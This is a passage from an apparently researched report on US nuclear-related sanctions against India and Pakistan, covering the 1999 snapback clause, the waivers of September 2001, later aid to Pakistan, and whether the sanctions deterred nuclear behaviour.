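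Distrust of the President fits the Glenn Amendment well, given Glenn's reasons for removing the waiver in 1981. The wish to shift blame does not fit, because a President who cannot waive sanctions can blame Congress for them. When farmers and exporters protested in 1998, members of Congress had to vote on relief themselves. For India and Pakistan, the Brownback amendments turned the Glenn Amendment into the kind of law Hathaway describes, in which Congress writes the penalty and the President is responsible for deciding whether to apply it.

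Supporters of the wheat exemption argued that narrower sanctions would keep public support at home and so last longer. Hathaway calls this an elaborate rationalisation, and the Senate's conduct supports him. Members who wanted to preserve the remaining sanctions would have had reason to defend them, but the Senate adopted the far broader Brownback amendment the day after the wheat bill became law.

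Later events fit the argument better. Sanctions on wheat, bank loans and export finance lasted two to seven months. The bans on arms sales and on nuclear and missile technology, which cost few American voters money, lasted until September 2001. They lasted partly because the 1998 amendment did not let the President waive them. But the bans stayed for almost two years after he gained that power in October 1999, which is better evidence that a narrow penalty can last. Even the Entity List followed this pattern, since Commerce first relaxed the part that obstructed ordinary trade.

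Narrowing a sanction also reduces what the offender loses. The 1998 measures that lasted longest did little harm to the United States, and Pakistan had gone without most American arms since 1990. A narrow penalty may therefore last long enough to serve as a symbol while doing little to deter a third country from testing.

### The snapback

Congress attached one lasting condition to the 1999 law. Either country's waivers lapse if it detonates another nuclear device or does something else that would trigger the Glenn Amendment, such as transferring a bomb to a non-nuclear-weapon state. The condition applies to each country separately, so a Pakistani test would not affect India's waivers.

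A new test would trigger the Glenn Amendment even without the snapback. The snapback mainly stops an old waiver from cancelling the new penalty, so a President who wanted to protect relations with India could not simply leave its existing relief in place. This restores the automatic penalty that Congress had otherwise removed. But the snapback does not enforce most of what Washington had asked for in 1998. India or Pakistan could deploy weapons, test missiles, keep making bomb material and refuse to sign the test ban without losing any waivers.

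The snapback also covers the broader waivers of September 2001, because Bush issued them under the same provision of the 1999 law (*Waiver of Nuclear-Related Sanctions on India and Pakistan*, Federal Register, 2001). The snapback clause appears to remain in force, since Justia's copy of the 2020 U.S. Code still includes the 1999 provision and records the repeal of the 1998 one. Neither country has tested since May 1998, so nobody has had to apply the clause.

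India is now subject to a second clause of the same kind. In 2006 Congress authorized the President to waive legal obstacles to civil nuclear trade with India. The U.S. Code's *Inoperability of determination and waivers* (2006), still current in September 2025, ends those waivers if the President determines that India has detonated a nuclear device after 18 December 2006.

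## The waivers of September 2001

Nearly two years after Congress gave the President permanent authority to waive the nuclear sanctions, many of them were still in force. On 10 September 2001 India could borrow from American banks and buy American goods on government credit, but it could not buy American weapons, and the Commerce Department refused it any export controlled for nuclear or missile reasons. Washington had made two small exceptions for military equipment that year. In January it let India buy parts for its Sea King naval helicopters, which the navy had grounded for lack of spares, and on 9 August it let Pakistan buy ammunition and spare vehicle and helicopter parts for its UN peacekeepers in Sierra Leone.

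Pakistan was also under several restrictions unrelated to the 1998 tests. The Pressler and Symington amendments still barred arms and some aid. The October 1999 coup had triggered a ban on most foreign aid, and late debt repayments had triggered two more, in September 2000 and March 2001. Washington had also imposed two-year missile sanctions on the defence ministry, the national space agency and the National Development Complex, a branch of the atomic energy commission. The table combines the list in the U.S. State Department's *Sanctions on India and Pakistan* (2001) with the legal history in Grimmett.

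| Restriction | India, 10 September 2001 | Pakistan, 10 September 2001 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on arms sales and military financing | In force | In force | Waived 22 September |
| Refusal of nuclear- and missile-related exports | In force | In force | Waived 22 September |
| American opposition to international loans, except for basic human needs | In force | In force | Waived 22 September |
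| Ban on government export finance and investment insurance | Already waived | In force | Waived 22 September |
| Pressler and Symington bans | Did not apply | In force | Waived 22 September |
| Entity List | In force | In force | Commerce cut it on 1 October |
| Ban on aid after a coup | Did not apply | In force | Law of 27 October |
| Bans on aid to countries behind on their debts | Did not apply | In force | Law of 27 October |
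| Missile sanctions on named bodies | Did not apply | In force | Not part of the September waiver |

### Relief for India before the attacks

Bush took office in January 2001 with doubts about sanctions and an interest in India as a military partner. Comparative Connections' *Visible to the Naked Eye*, a review of US–India relations in 2001, describes how quickly the tone changed. On 1 May Bush proposed a new strategic framework built around missile defence. India welcomed much of the plan within a day but opposed any unilateral American withdrawal from the treaty limiting such defences. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage flew to Delhi the following week to discuss it. On 17 May Christina Rocca, Bush's nominee to run South Asia policy at the State Department, told senators that "the sanctions have to go". In July General Henry Shelton became the first chairman of the US Joint Chiefs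 of Staff to visit India.

Armitage promised progress on sanctions "at a speed visible to the naked eye". He said that experts in his own department wanted to phase out the sanctions over four or five months. Some senior Democrats on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee were reportedly annoyed that he was discussing dates at all.

Some members of Congress had been pressing for relief since the spring. On 3 April 47 members from both parties signed a letter asking Bush to re-engage India so that the sanctions could be lifted, according to Comparative Connections. The same day Representative Jim McDermott introduced a bill to remove the nuclear sanctions on both India and Pakistan. Biden, who now chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, wrote to Bush on 24 August. Yerkey (2001), a trade reporter, quotes him as arguing that the sanctions had "outlived their usefulness" and might be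 "impeding non-proliferation efforts rather than aiding them". Biden wanted Bush to waive the sanctions on India and hoped that India would respond with goodwill. If it took concrete steps, he wrote, Congress would be more likely to repeal the sanctions altogether. Tom Lantos, the senior Democrat on the House International Relations Committee, wrote in support four days later. On 5 September McDermott and Ed Royce, the two chairmen of the India caucus, sent a letter with 48 other members, asking Bush to consider substantial changes to the Entity List as well.

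Officials gave mostly strategic and commercial reasons for lifting the sanctions. State Department spokesman Richard Boucher said that India was becoming more important as its economy grew. According to PTI's *US move to lift sanctions against India to set example for Pak* (2001), which summarizes a New York Times report, officials called the sanctions as much symbolic as practical and accepted that India would remain a nuclear power. Biden said that relief would reward India's better record on selling nuclear materials abroad and set an example for Pakistan.

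Lantos also credited India for its testing moratorium and its export controls. India had claimed both since 1998, so they cannot explain why Washington was ready to act in 2001. India had still not signed the test ban treaty, and the new administration was no longer asking it to. Before the attacks, the United States was preparing to lift the sanctions because it wanted something from India other than nonproliferation commitments.

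The administration planned to start work with Congress in early September. Officials told Yerkey that an announcement might come before or during a meeting between Bush and Vajpayee planned for the week of 24 September in New York. But on 6 September the American ambassador, Robert Blackwill, was still promising to consult Congress. In a speech in Mumbai, *The Future of US-India Relations* (Blackwill 2001), he said the administration wanted to be sure that no step on sanctions would undermine "the global non-proliferation regime".

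### The determination of 22 September

After the attacks of 11 September the United States needed access to Afghanistan, and Pakistan had a long border with it and close ties to the Taliban. General Pervez Musharraf, who had led the 1999 coup, agreed to help. In a televised speech on 19 September he said he had acted out of concern for Pakistan's security, its economy, its "strategic nuclear and missile assets" and Kashmir. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Lifts 1998 South Asia Sanctions* (2001) reports that he said India had offered the Americans its bases in the hope of getting Pakistan declared a terrorist state. Musharraf was therefore presenting cooperation partly as a way to protect the weapons programme that had led to the sanctions.

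Bush signed Presidential Determination 2001-28 three days later. The text, printed in the Federal Register, has two operative sentences. In the first, Bush certified that applying three Glenn Amendment sanctions to India and Pakistan "would not be in the national security interests of the United States". These sanctions banned arms sales and licences, military financing, and exports of specific goods and technology. The 1999 law required the certification for these three because what they banned had military uses.

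In the second sentence, Bush waived everything else that the 1999 law allowed him to waive, "to the extent not already waived". This covered the rest of the Glenn Amendment, the Symington Amendment, the Pressler Amendment and a parallel ban in the law that governs the Export-Import Bank. Pakistan gained much more from this than India did, because Clinton had waived so little for Pakistan after the coup.

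Bush attached no conditions and gave no reasons beyond the phrase the law required. The determination does not mention Afghanistan, terrorism, or any of the steps on testing, missiles and fissile material that Washington had asked for in 1998.

Secretary of State Colin Powell explained the waivers on television the next day. When an NBC interviewer asked whether Washington had lifted the sanctions on Pakistan as a reward, he answered that the government had been considering waivers for both countries "for some months now", and then cited Pakistan's "very forthcoming position" (U.S. State Department's *Powell Says Campaign Against Terrorism Has Begun* (2001)). He told ABC that he had decided "some weeks ago" to recommend lifting some of the sanctions, but did not say whether he meant those on Pakistan. Asked whether the decision might come back to haunt the United States, he said he did not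 think so, because both countries were behaving responsibly (U.S. State Department's *Powell Says U.S. Focusing on Usama bin Laden and al-Qaida* (2001)). On 24 September, Boucher said more bluntly, "We intend to support those who support us."

Arms sales did not resume automatically. The 1999 law kept the usual rule that the President must notify Congress before licensing a large arms export.

### The cuts to the Entity List

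The waiver did not change the Entity List, which the Commerce Department cut separately on 1 October. The department's rule left four Indian and 20 Pakistani entries, down from roughly 300 names in November 1998.

The cut on the Indian side was smaller than the figure suggests, because the four entries name 16 organisations, including the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, four defence laboratories and most of the space agency's main sites. They also cover India's nuclear reactors, reprocessing plants and heavy water plants as a class. Pakistan's entries include A. Q. Khan's laboratory at Kahuta, the atomic energy commission and several small trading companies.

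The Department of Commerce also ended its policy of refusing nuclear- and missile-related exports. Exporters still needed a licence for them, but officials would now judge each application on its merits. They also needed a licence to export anything to firms still on the list, or to export any item, however ordinary, to a buyer they knew would use it in weapons of mass destruction.

Sinha, the Indian finance minister, said that sanctions had "no meaning" for the economy, "except for certain defence supplies". Those supplies mattered to the armed forces. *Out of the blacklist* (2001), in the Indian news magazine Frontline, reports that the United States had been holding the flight control system of India's Light Combat Aircraft, which Indian engineers had sent there for evaluation. India also needed American engines for the first of these aircraft. Its army had wanted to buy radars abroad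 for locating enemy guns, but fought the Kargil war of 1999 without them. By December 2001 Washington had approved export licences for such radars and agreed to speed up its review of the engines.

Commentators disagreed about how much the waivers would help India get international loans. Wagner, in *Bush Waives Nuclear-Related Sanctions on India, Pakistan*, an October 2001 article in Arms Control Today, thought the most important gain for India was that Washington could again support its applications to the World Bank. Frontline expected little effect, because the United States had opposed only some projects and the Bank was already lending India large sums. Frontline's view fits the Bank's record better, since other members had outvoted the United States on some loans to India in April 2000.

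### Why Pakistan still could not receive most aid

The September waiver removed the nuclear reasons for denying Pakistan aid but left the others in place. The annual foreign aid law barred aid to any country whose army had overthrown an elected leader, and Bush could lift that ban only by certifying that democracy had returned. A second rule barred most aid to a country more than six months behind on its debts to the United States. A third did the same after twelve months, and the President could not waive it.

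The waivers immediately allowed Pakistan to buy spare parts commercially and the United States to support IMF and World Bank loans to Pakistan. A State Department official told Wagner that the ban on spare parts had had "a strong impact" on Pakistan's armed forces.

Bush then found ways around the remaining restrictions. On 24 September the American ambassador signed an agreement to reschedule $379 million of Pakistan's debt, enough to clear the arrears. The Congressional Research Service (2001) said the debt restrictions could end 30 days after Congress received notice of the agreement. On 28 September Bush used an emergency power in the Foreign Assistance Act to give Pakistan $50 million despite the restrictions, and he used it to give another $50 million on 16 October. Frontline described this power as a way around nearly all the coup and debt restrictions, but it provided only $100 million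 of the $600 million the administration was planning.

Bush needed Congress for a lasting solution. On 25 September Senator Brownback introduced a bill that would have let the President give either country aid and arms for two years, regardless of other laws, if this served the fight against terrorism. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee narrowed the bill to cover only specific restrictions on Pakistan. The Senate passed it on 4 October and the House on 16 October, and Bush signed it on 27 October.

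The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 107-57* (2001) dealt with each obstacle separately:

- The coup ban would not apply to Pakistan in the 2002 fiscal year. For 2003 the President could waive it if he certified that this would help Pakistan return to democracy and was important in the fight against terrorism.
- The two debt rules would not apply to Pakistan.
- The President could waive missile sanctions from before 2001 without the usual notice period. This covered the defence ministry and the space agency, but not the National Development Complex.
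- Congress would get shorter notice of emergency military aid and surplus weapons when the President gave them for use against terrorism.

A House aide had predicted little resistance, since the mood after the attacks was "to give the administration what it asks for". Representative Gary Ackerman, a supporter of India, voted for the bill with "serious reservations". He warned that Pakistan would probably use American weapons against India and said the United States should keep pressing for democracy. According to Wagner's *Bush Authorized to Lift Sanctions on Pakistan*, the law freed Pakistan from most American military sanctions and all economic ones for the first time since 1990.

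### Aid, debt relief and arms

The first package for Pakistan totaled $600 million, made up of the two emergency payments and $500 million from the money that Congress had voted after the attacks. Pakistan also received $73 million for security on the Afghan border and $25 million for refugees. On 26 September the IMF approved the last $135 million of a $600 million loan.

The administration's budget request for 2003 shows how much U.S. relations with both countries had changed. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the Congressional Research Service. They exclude emergency funding, and the totals are sums of the lines shown.

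| Programme | India, 2001 actual | India, 2003 request | Pakistan, 2001 actual | Pakistan, 2003 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development aid | 53.4 | 75.2 | 0 | 50 |
| Economic support for strategic partners | 5.0 | 25 | 0 | 200 |
| Military training | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Military financing | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Narcotics control | None listed | None listed | 3.5 | 4 |
| Total | 58.9 | 151.2 | 3.5 | 305 |

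Bush requested the same amount of military financing for India and Pakistan. Such financing would have been illegal for both countries a few months earlier. Most of the difference between the two aid requests was economic support for Pakistan.

Pakistan received larger sums later. *Direct Overt U.S. Aid and Military Reimbursements to Pakistan, FY2002-FY2011* (Kronstadt, 2010) lists $12.6 billion in security-related money from 2002 to 2010. About $8.1 billion of it was Coalition Support Funds, which reimbursed Pakistan for supporting American operations. Another $2.2 billion was military financing, which the Glenn and Pressler amendments had both prohibited. Total military financing since 2002 reached about $4.1 billion by 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Direct Overt U.S. Aid Appropriations for and Military Reimbursements to Pakistan, FY2002-FY2020* (2019), which lists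 none for 2018.

In January 2018 President Donald Trump complained that the United States had "foolishly" given Pakistan more than $33 billion over 15 years (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, 2018). But nearly two-thirds of the security total up to 2010 consisted of reimbursements for services rather than gifts, and these gave Pakistan a source of income that depended on the war.

### How much the attacks changed

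Powell's remarks on 23 September are, on their own, weak evidence of why the sanctions were waived. He had a reason to play down the idea that the waivers were a reward, because it implied that a state could get non-proliferation sanctions lifted in return for favours. For India, however, press reports and letters from August confirm that relief was already on its way. Bush signed the waiver two days before the week in which officials had hoped to announce it. If that schedule was realistic, the attacks hardly changed the timetable for India.

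The schedule was probably too optimistic. State Department experts wanted to move gradually, Blackwill was still cautious on 6 September, and the administration had not finished consulting Congress. Wagner adds that the administration apparently preferred to act on both countries together and that doubts about Pakistan held it up. Comparative Connections concludes that without the attacks the debate might well have continued into 2002. Once Bush had waived everything after the attacks, there was also no longer any reason to discuss Indian concessions. Biden had wanted to hold back full repeal until India took further steps, and the review suggests that American and Indian officials may have been discussing such steps too.

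India might also have received its waiver on 22 September even if nobody had been preparing one. The Congressional Research Service writes that Washington urgently had to repair relations with Pakistan and keep parity with India. Lifting sanctions only on Pakistan, which had a military government and the worse export record, would have been very awkward. The attacks therefore gave Washington a second reason to grant India relief it had already decided on, and it is fair to say they hastened that relief, perhaps by weeks or months.

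There is strong evidence that US policy on Pakistan reversed. On 28 August, Lantos told Bush that he did not think "a comprehensive lifting of sanctions on Pakistan is warranted or advisable", citing Chinese missile and nuclear transfers and Pakistan's ties to the Taliban (PTI's *Lantos urges lifting of economic sanctions on India* (2001)). On 14 September, three days after the attacks, he introduced a bill to end the nuclear sanctions on India alone. The administration was still adding penalties in early September, when it sanctioned the National Development Complex over missile technology from China, and the official notice appeared on 11 September. The Nautilus Institute's *SANDNet Weekly Update, September 5, 2001* (2001) summarises a report by the journalist Umer Farooq, who thought the new penalty would barely affect Pakistan's missiles but would damage its hopes of wider relief.

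Biden's change of position is the clearest test, because he was the same person on the same committee throughout. In August he said there was a case for relieving Pakistan, but he wanted to settle the question of Chinese missile technology first. On 20 September he welcomed reports that relief was coming. He said Washington had asked Pakistan to choose sides, and "we, in turn, must stand with them". Henry Hyde, the Republican chairman of the House International Relations Committee, said the same day, "We have to give something to them." Over the previous four weeks the missile question had come no closer to an answer, and Pakistan's nuclear programme and military government had not changed.

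Pakistan might have received partial relief in 2001 or 2002 even without the attacks. McDermott's April bill covered Pakistan as well as India, and Powell had met Pakistan's foreign minister in June and reportedly discussed sanctions. Lantos's letter shows that Bush was considering waivers of "certain sanctions" on Pakistan before the attacks. Some senators favoured such waivers, and one official told the New York Times that relief for India was "not an either/or game". But nothing suggests that Washington was about to waive the Pressler and Symington amendments and the arms ban together, and Congress had shown no interest in excusing the coup. The war gave Washington a motive for relief on that scale, much as the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had in 1980.

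### The Khan network and the laws that remain

In early 2004 A. Q. Khan's smuggling network was exposed, and Khan, whose laboratory was still on the Entity List, publicly admitted that he had passed nuclear technology to other countries. This was a serious proliferation offence by an essential partner of Washington, but there is no sign of a penalty in the American aid figures. Kronstadt counts $1.31 billion in security-related money for Pakistan in the 2005 fiscal year, against an average of $1.22 billion in the three years before. Military financing was $299 million in 2005, compared with $375 million for those three years combined.

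The law allowed Bush to continue. The Symington Amendment penalises a country that exports enrichment equipment without safeguards, but he had waived it for Pakistan without a time limit. The snapback in the 1999 law covers only the acts listed in the Glenn Amendment, which do not include selling centrifuges to another state. Supplying bomb designs or components is on the list and could have ended Pakistan's waivers, but only if the President found that the country itself had done it. If Bush had made that finding, he would have had to stop most aid or excuse Pakistan a second time, during the same war that had led him to excuse it the first time.

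India's and Pakistan's positions under American law then diverged further. In 2008 India and the United States concluded an agreement that opened civil nuclear trade between them, which the 2001 waivers had not done.

Congress never repealed the older laws. PolicyRisk's *Title 22, §2375* shows that the section containing the Pressler Amendment is still in the U.S. Code and opens by describing the Soviet forces occupying Afghanistan as a threat to Pakistan. Pakistan's relief from the amendment still depends on Bush's waiver.

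## Whether the sanctions changed nuclear behaviour

Neither India nor Pakistan has tested a nuclear device since May 1998, so both have clearly done one of the seven things Washington asked of them that June. On most of the others, both have moved further from what the United States wanted, and they started doing so while many of the sanctions were still in force. It is harder to tell whether the sanctions discouraged other countries.

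### What became of the benchmarks

American officials called their requests benchmarks because India and Pakistan were supposed to earn sanctions relief by meeting them. The table below uses the State Department's list of June 1998, as Morrow and Carriere summarise it. The warhead figures are Kristensen and Korda's (2026) estimates for January 2026, from *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the latest yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

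| Benchmark | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Stop nuclear testing | No test since May 1998 | No test since May 1998 |
| Sign the test ban treaty at once | Not signed | Not signed |
| Do not deploy nuclear weapons or test missiles | Still tests missiles; may have put a few warheads on a submarine | Still tests missiles; is developing weapons for use at sea |
| Stop making fissile material for weapons | About 190 warheads, with more in production | About 170 warheads, and a growing stock of material |
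| Cooperate in Geneva talks on a treaty to end such production | Accepted talks in 1998; no treaty | Accepted talks in 1998, later blocked them |
| Control sensitive exports | New law in 2005 | Khan network exposed in 2004; new law the same year |
| Reduce tensions, including over Kashmir | Fighting in 1999 and 2025 | Fighting in 1999 and 2025 |

The sanctions probably did not cause the halt in testing. India declared its moratorium within weeks of its tests, before Washington had worked out what most of the penalties covered, and it had gone 24 years without a test before 1998. According to the Congressional Research Service, many experts thought five explosions could not meet the technical needs of a weapons programme, while others thought India might have gathered enough data to stop.

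A stronger argument that the threat of sanctions has deterred testing comes from the years since 1998. If American officials were right that India's thermonuclear device failed, its scientists have had a good reason to test again for 28 years. If India tested again, it would lose its waivers under the snapback clause and, since the agreement of 2008, its civil nuclear trade with the United States, so it has more to lose from a test now than it had in 1998. However, no Indian government has said that this is why it has not tested again, and Pakistan, which has usually followed India's lead on testing, has had no Indian test to respond to.

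India and Pakistan were never likely to accept the limits on weapons. India has long kept its warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. Kristensen and Korda think this may be changing, because India now stores some missiles in sealed canisters and sends a submarine on occasional deterrence patrols. The Wire's *India deploys 12 nuclear warheads mounted on missiles during peacetime* points out that SIPRI's table lists 12 deployed Indian warheads. In March 2024 India tested a missile, the Agni-V, that reportedly carried several warheads able to hit separate targets. Pakistan's stockpile seems to have stayed level in 2025, but the country is adding delivery systems and fissile material, so its arsenal will probably grow.

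India has increasingly built its longer-range missiles with China in mind. American sanctions could make the missiles more expensive but could not remove that motive.

Both countries now have stricter export laws, but the sanctions probably did not cause them. Pakistan passed its law in September 2004 and India in 2005, years after Bush had waived the penalties. By then, Khan had confessed and the Security Council had adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to have export controls. The resolution and the embarrassment of the Khan affair are more likely causes.

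In February 1999 Vajpayee travelled to Lahore to meet Sharif, and the two governments agreed to warn each other of missile tests and to keep their testing moratoria. Three months later Indian and Pakistani troops were fighting at Kargil. In May 2025 India used conventional weapons to attack Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles. Both governments took care to keep that conflict from escalating, but SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) counts it among the events that challenge the logic of nuclear deterrence.

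### What Talbott and Singh were bargaining over

The United States pursued these benchmarks mainly through a long negotiation between Strobe Talbott and Jaswant Singh, Vajpayee's envoy, who became foreign minister in December 1998. Talbott held parallel talks with Pakistan. In his memoir *Engaging India* (2004), he counts fourteen meetings with Singh between June 1998 and September 2000.

Singh had set out the Indian position in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, an essay in Foreign Affairs in the autumn of 1998. He repeated India's old complaint that the Non-Proliferation Treaty was discriminatory, and added that India had nuclear-armed neighbours and had gained no measurable benefit from decades of restraint. He did not offer to reverse the tests. India wanted the United States to accept it as a responsible nuclear power and to stop denying it technology.

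India and the United States were closest on testing and exports. India could turn its moratorium into a legal commitment by signing the test ban treaty, tighten its export controls and join talks on fissile material. It would not stop making that material during the talks, and it insisted on deciding for itself how large a deterrent it needed. Washington could offer sanctions relief, a visit by Clinton and better relations.

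Both countries moved towards the test ban treaty while the sanctions were at their fullest. In late September 1998 Sharif told the UN General Assembly that Pakistan was prepared to join the treaty by September 1999, but only in conditions free from coercion, by which he meant the sanctions. A day later Vajpayee said that India wanted to conclude its talks so that the treaty's entry into force would not be delayed beyond September 1999. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, including India, Pakistan and the United States.

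These statements are the best sign that the sanctions had some influence. Pakistan had previously said that it would sign only when India did, and India had rejected the treaty outright. But neither leader promised to sign without conditions, and both gave up little by making the statements. They may have made them mainly to help the American officials who were asking Congress for a waiver.

An article published that December, *Feasible deals with India and Pakistan after the nuclear tests* (1998), described three ways in which the bargaining might end:

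- The two countries could join the test ban in return for an end to the general economic sanctions. This would appeal to the Clinton administration and help India's economy, but might be hard to sell at home in both countries.
- India, Pakistan or both could settle for less, by cooperating with the test ban organisation and being more open about their controls on nuclear exports.
- American companies could wear down the sanctions without any substantial international agreement.

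The third outcome came closest to what happened. Clinton announced his first waiver about six weeks after the two speeches, when neither country had signed anything.

The waiver weakened Talbott's position with India less than the votes in Congress did, because it left in place the bans on arms and sensitive technology, which Singh had more reason to care about. The votes let India expect relief without signing the test ban treaty. Talbott wrote in his memoir that India's strategy was to wait until the United States got tired of objecting and accepted a nuclear-armed India. He judged that Singh came closer to achieving his aims than he himself did.

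### Why neither country signed

Neither country had signed the treaty by the end of September 1999, largely because of events in South Asia. Vajpayee's government lost a confidence vote by one vote in April 1999 and stayed on as a caretaker until that autumn's election. It spent the early summer fighting at Kargil. A caretaker government could hardly have signed a treaty that India had opposed for years.

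Pakistan should have been easier to influence, because it needed foreign money far more urgently than India did. The Congressional Research Service's November 1998 report listed the option of concentrating on Pakistan, in the hope that a Pakistani signature would give the effort momentum. But Washington had already decided it could not risk a Pakistani default, so it could not credibly threaten to withhold IMF help. On 12 October 1999 the army removed Sharif, who had made the pledge.

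On 13 October 1999, the US Senate rejected the test ban treaty by 51 votes to 48, well short of the two-thirds majority needed for approval. Vajpayee was sworn in again as India's prime minister the same day. The next day, the Senate passed the second Brownback amendment, which let the President waive sanctions on India and Pakistan, neither of which had signed the treaty.

The Senate's rejection of the treaty helps to explain why India and Pakistan did not sign it afterwards, though not why they had missed the earlier deadline. Clinton had signed the treaty in 1996 and the United States was not testing, so American diplomats could still ask India to sign, but Indian opponents of the treaty could now reply that the United States would not ratify it either. Clinton visited India in March 2000 but did not persuade it to sign. India's and Pakistan's tests may have contributed to the Senate's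 vote, since the Congressional Research Service had warned in 1998 that the tests made American ratification harder.

Bell et al. (2023) list domestic political consensus as one of the foundations of American non-proliferation policy, because it gives Washington's deals long-term credibility. Talbott was negotiating without that consensus. Many of the senators whose votes he needed to support the treaty opposed it, and almost all of them had voted to weaken the sanctions.

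### Whether longer sanctions would have worked

Morrow and Carriere decline to judge whether the sanctions changed policy, because the United States eased them "too quickly to present a good test". Their economic figures show why six months was too short a test, at least for India.

The freeze on aid did not apply to projects already under way, and a World Bank project loan normally takes four to eight years to pay out. As a result, India received $2.726 billion in foreign assistance in the year from April 1998, only five percent less than the year before. The freeze on lending would have begun to hurt seriously only after several years, but the United States stopped blocking loans to India within nine months.

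Private investors reacted faster. In the quarter that included the tests, India's net inflow of capital was about $4.2 billion lower than a year earlier, a drop equal to about one percent of its economy. Morrow and Carriere attribute part of the decline in private capital to what investors expected the sanctions to do. But India had $26 billion in foreign currency at the end of April 1998, enough to pay for about six months of imports. It also sold more than $4 billion in bonds to Indians living abroad, and by October its reserves were higher than before the tests.

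Pakistan was much more vulnerable than India because it was close to running out of foreign currency, and a longer freeze would probably have forced it to concede something. Signing the test ban was a realistic concession, since Sharif had offered to sign and testing again had little military value unless India did so. Pakistan was much less likely to halt bomb production. It had refused to destroy its bomb cores after 1990, even though it lost American aid for years as a result.

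### Sanctions that work before anyone imposes them

Nuclear sanctions may still be useful even though they failed to change India's and Pakistan's policies. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, the political scientist Nicholas Miller (2014) argues that they work mostly by deterring governments from starting weapons programmes, which is hard to observe. In his account, a rational leader weighs the value of a bomb against the harm sanctions would do and the chance that Washington will impose them. The harm depends mostly on how much the country relies on the United States, for example for trade, aid or protection by American troops. Sanctions became more likely in the late 1970s, when Congress wrote them into law and Washington began to use them regularly.

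If this is right, countries that depend heavily on the United States will mostly decide not to start. The few that go ahead will have little to lose or want the bomb badly enough to accept the sanctions. The United States then imposes sanctions on the governments least likely to give in, so the sanctions appear to fail. Social scientists call this a selection effect, meaning that the cases one can observe differ systematically from those one cannot. In *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), which reviews Miller's later book, *Stopping the Bomb*, Matthew Fuhrmann compares it to speeding fines. Counting the tickets police write does not show how many drivers slowed down for fear of getting one.

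Miller tests the argument in three ways. He compares countries around the world between 1950 and 2000, and finds that those dependent on the United States became less likely to seek nuclear weapons once the sanctions policy was in place. He also lists every case in which the United States imposed nuclear sanctions. By the book's count, they stopped only three of 22 programmes already under way. Finally, he studies individual countries, including South Korea and Taiwan, which both gave up programmes under American pressure.

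According to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did so in the next three decades. Miller wants to explain this decline.

The reviewers in Saunders and colleagues name several other things that changed in the same years. Andrew Coe argues that Miller neglects the Soviet Union, which cooperated with the United States to prevent proliferation because each feared that the other would arm its friends. Julia Macdonald points to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed in the mid-1970s by countries that agreed to restrict their nuclear exports. Fuhrmann suspects that Miller's comparison of the years before and after 1976 may also pick up effects of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although the results look much the same when Miller accounts for treaty membership.

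These objections probably reduce the share of the decline due to sanctions, but they do not easily explain why dependence on the United States in particular began to matter after 1976. Export restrictions, for instance, should have held back countries without close ties to the United States at least as much as those with them.

### India, Pakistan and North Korea

Miller's argument is mainly about starting a programme, and both India and Pakistan had started theirs before Congress passed the laws of the late 1970s. He would therefore expect the 1998 sanctions to fail. But if every country that defies a threat counts as too independent or too determined to deter, no failure can count against the theory. To avoid this, one has to look at how much each country stood to lose before it acted.

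| Case | What the United States could withdraw | What the government expected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea and Taiwan, 1970s | Military protection, arms and trade | Probably no sanctions, since they began before the laws | Both stopped |
| Pakistan, 1980s | Billions of dollars in aid | An end to aid if it tested | Built a capability, did not test |
| India, 1998 | $51 million of yearly aid, export credit, technology | Sanctions written into law | Tested |
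| Pakistan, 1998 | Almost no aid; support at the IMF | Sanctions like those just imposed on India | Tested |
| North Korea, 2006 | Very little | More sanctions | Tested |

India fits the theory well. American aid was tiny compared with India's budget, and the larger losses were in trade finance, which mattered more to individual projects than to the whole economy. The Export-Import Bank estimated that the sanctions immediately affected about $500 million of American exports and might have affected another $3.5 billion if they had lasted.

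Pakistan is a more interesting case because its dependence changed over time. It did not test while American aid was flowing in the 1980s, but by 1998 earlier sanctions had left Washington with little more to threaten to take away. The Export-Import Bank had reopened for business with Pakistan only in February 1998, and the agency that insures American investors had returned in March. This pattern supports Miller, but India's tests explain the timing at least as well, since they gave Pakistan a far stronger motive than it had had in the 1980s.

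Pakistan's leaders knew when they tested that the country still depended on the IMF. The Congressional Research Service suggests that India's tests may have led them to hope for more sympathy abroad than if Pakistan had tested first. That hope had some basis, since Washington soon proved reluctant to let Pakistan default.

Miller allows that sanctions can still change a government's mind after the event if they surprise it. The government may have doubted that Washington would act, which is how he explains South Korea and Taiwan. In a doctoral thesis of the same year, Miller (2014) draws on the history of Taiwan and Pakistan to show that, for this to happen, the country must also depend on the United States. The size of the penalty can also surprise a government, for example when it expects American sanctions and finds that many countries join in.

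India and Pakistan must have expected Clinton to act, since the law required it, but the scale of the sanctions may have surprised India. Japan's freeze and the G8's postponement of World Bank loans went well beyond American law, and India's main opposition party at first asked whether the government had properly studied the economic effects. These wider measures gave the sanctions their best chance of working, but they depended on other countries staying united, and on World Bank lending that unity lasted less than a year.

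The United States had almost nothing to take away from North Korea. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme for eight years in exchange for benefits that included easier sanctions. The deal broke down in 2002, when the United States was behind on delivering the benefits and there was evidence that North Korea had secretly begun to enrich uranium. The sanctions that Washington has applied since then have not stopped North Korea from building an arsenal. It carried out its first nuclear test in October 2006, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that it now has about 60 warheads and enough material for at least 90.

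### Whether the waivers taught other states to wait

Miller's own argument partly supports the fear that quick relief would encourage other countries to test. If leaders weigh the expected harm from sanctions, a shorter penalty should deter them less.

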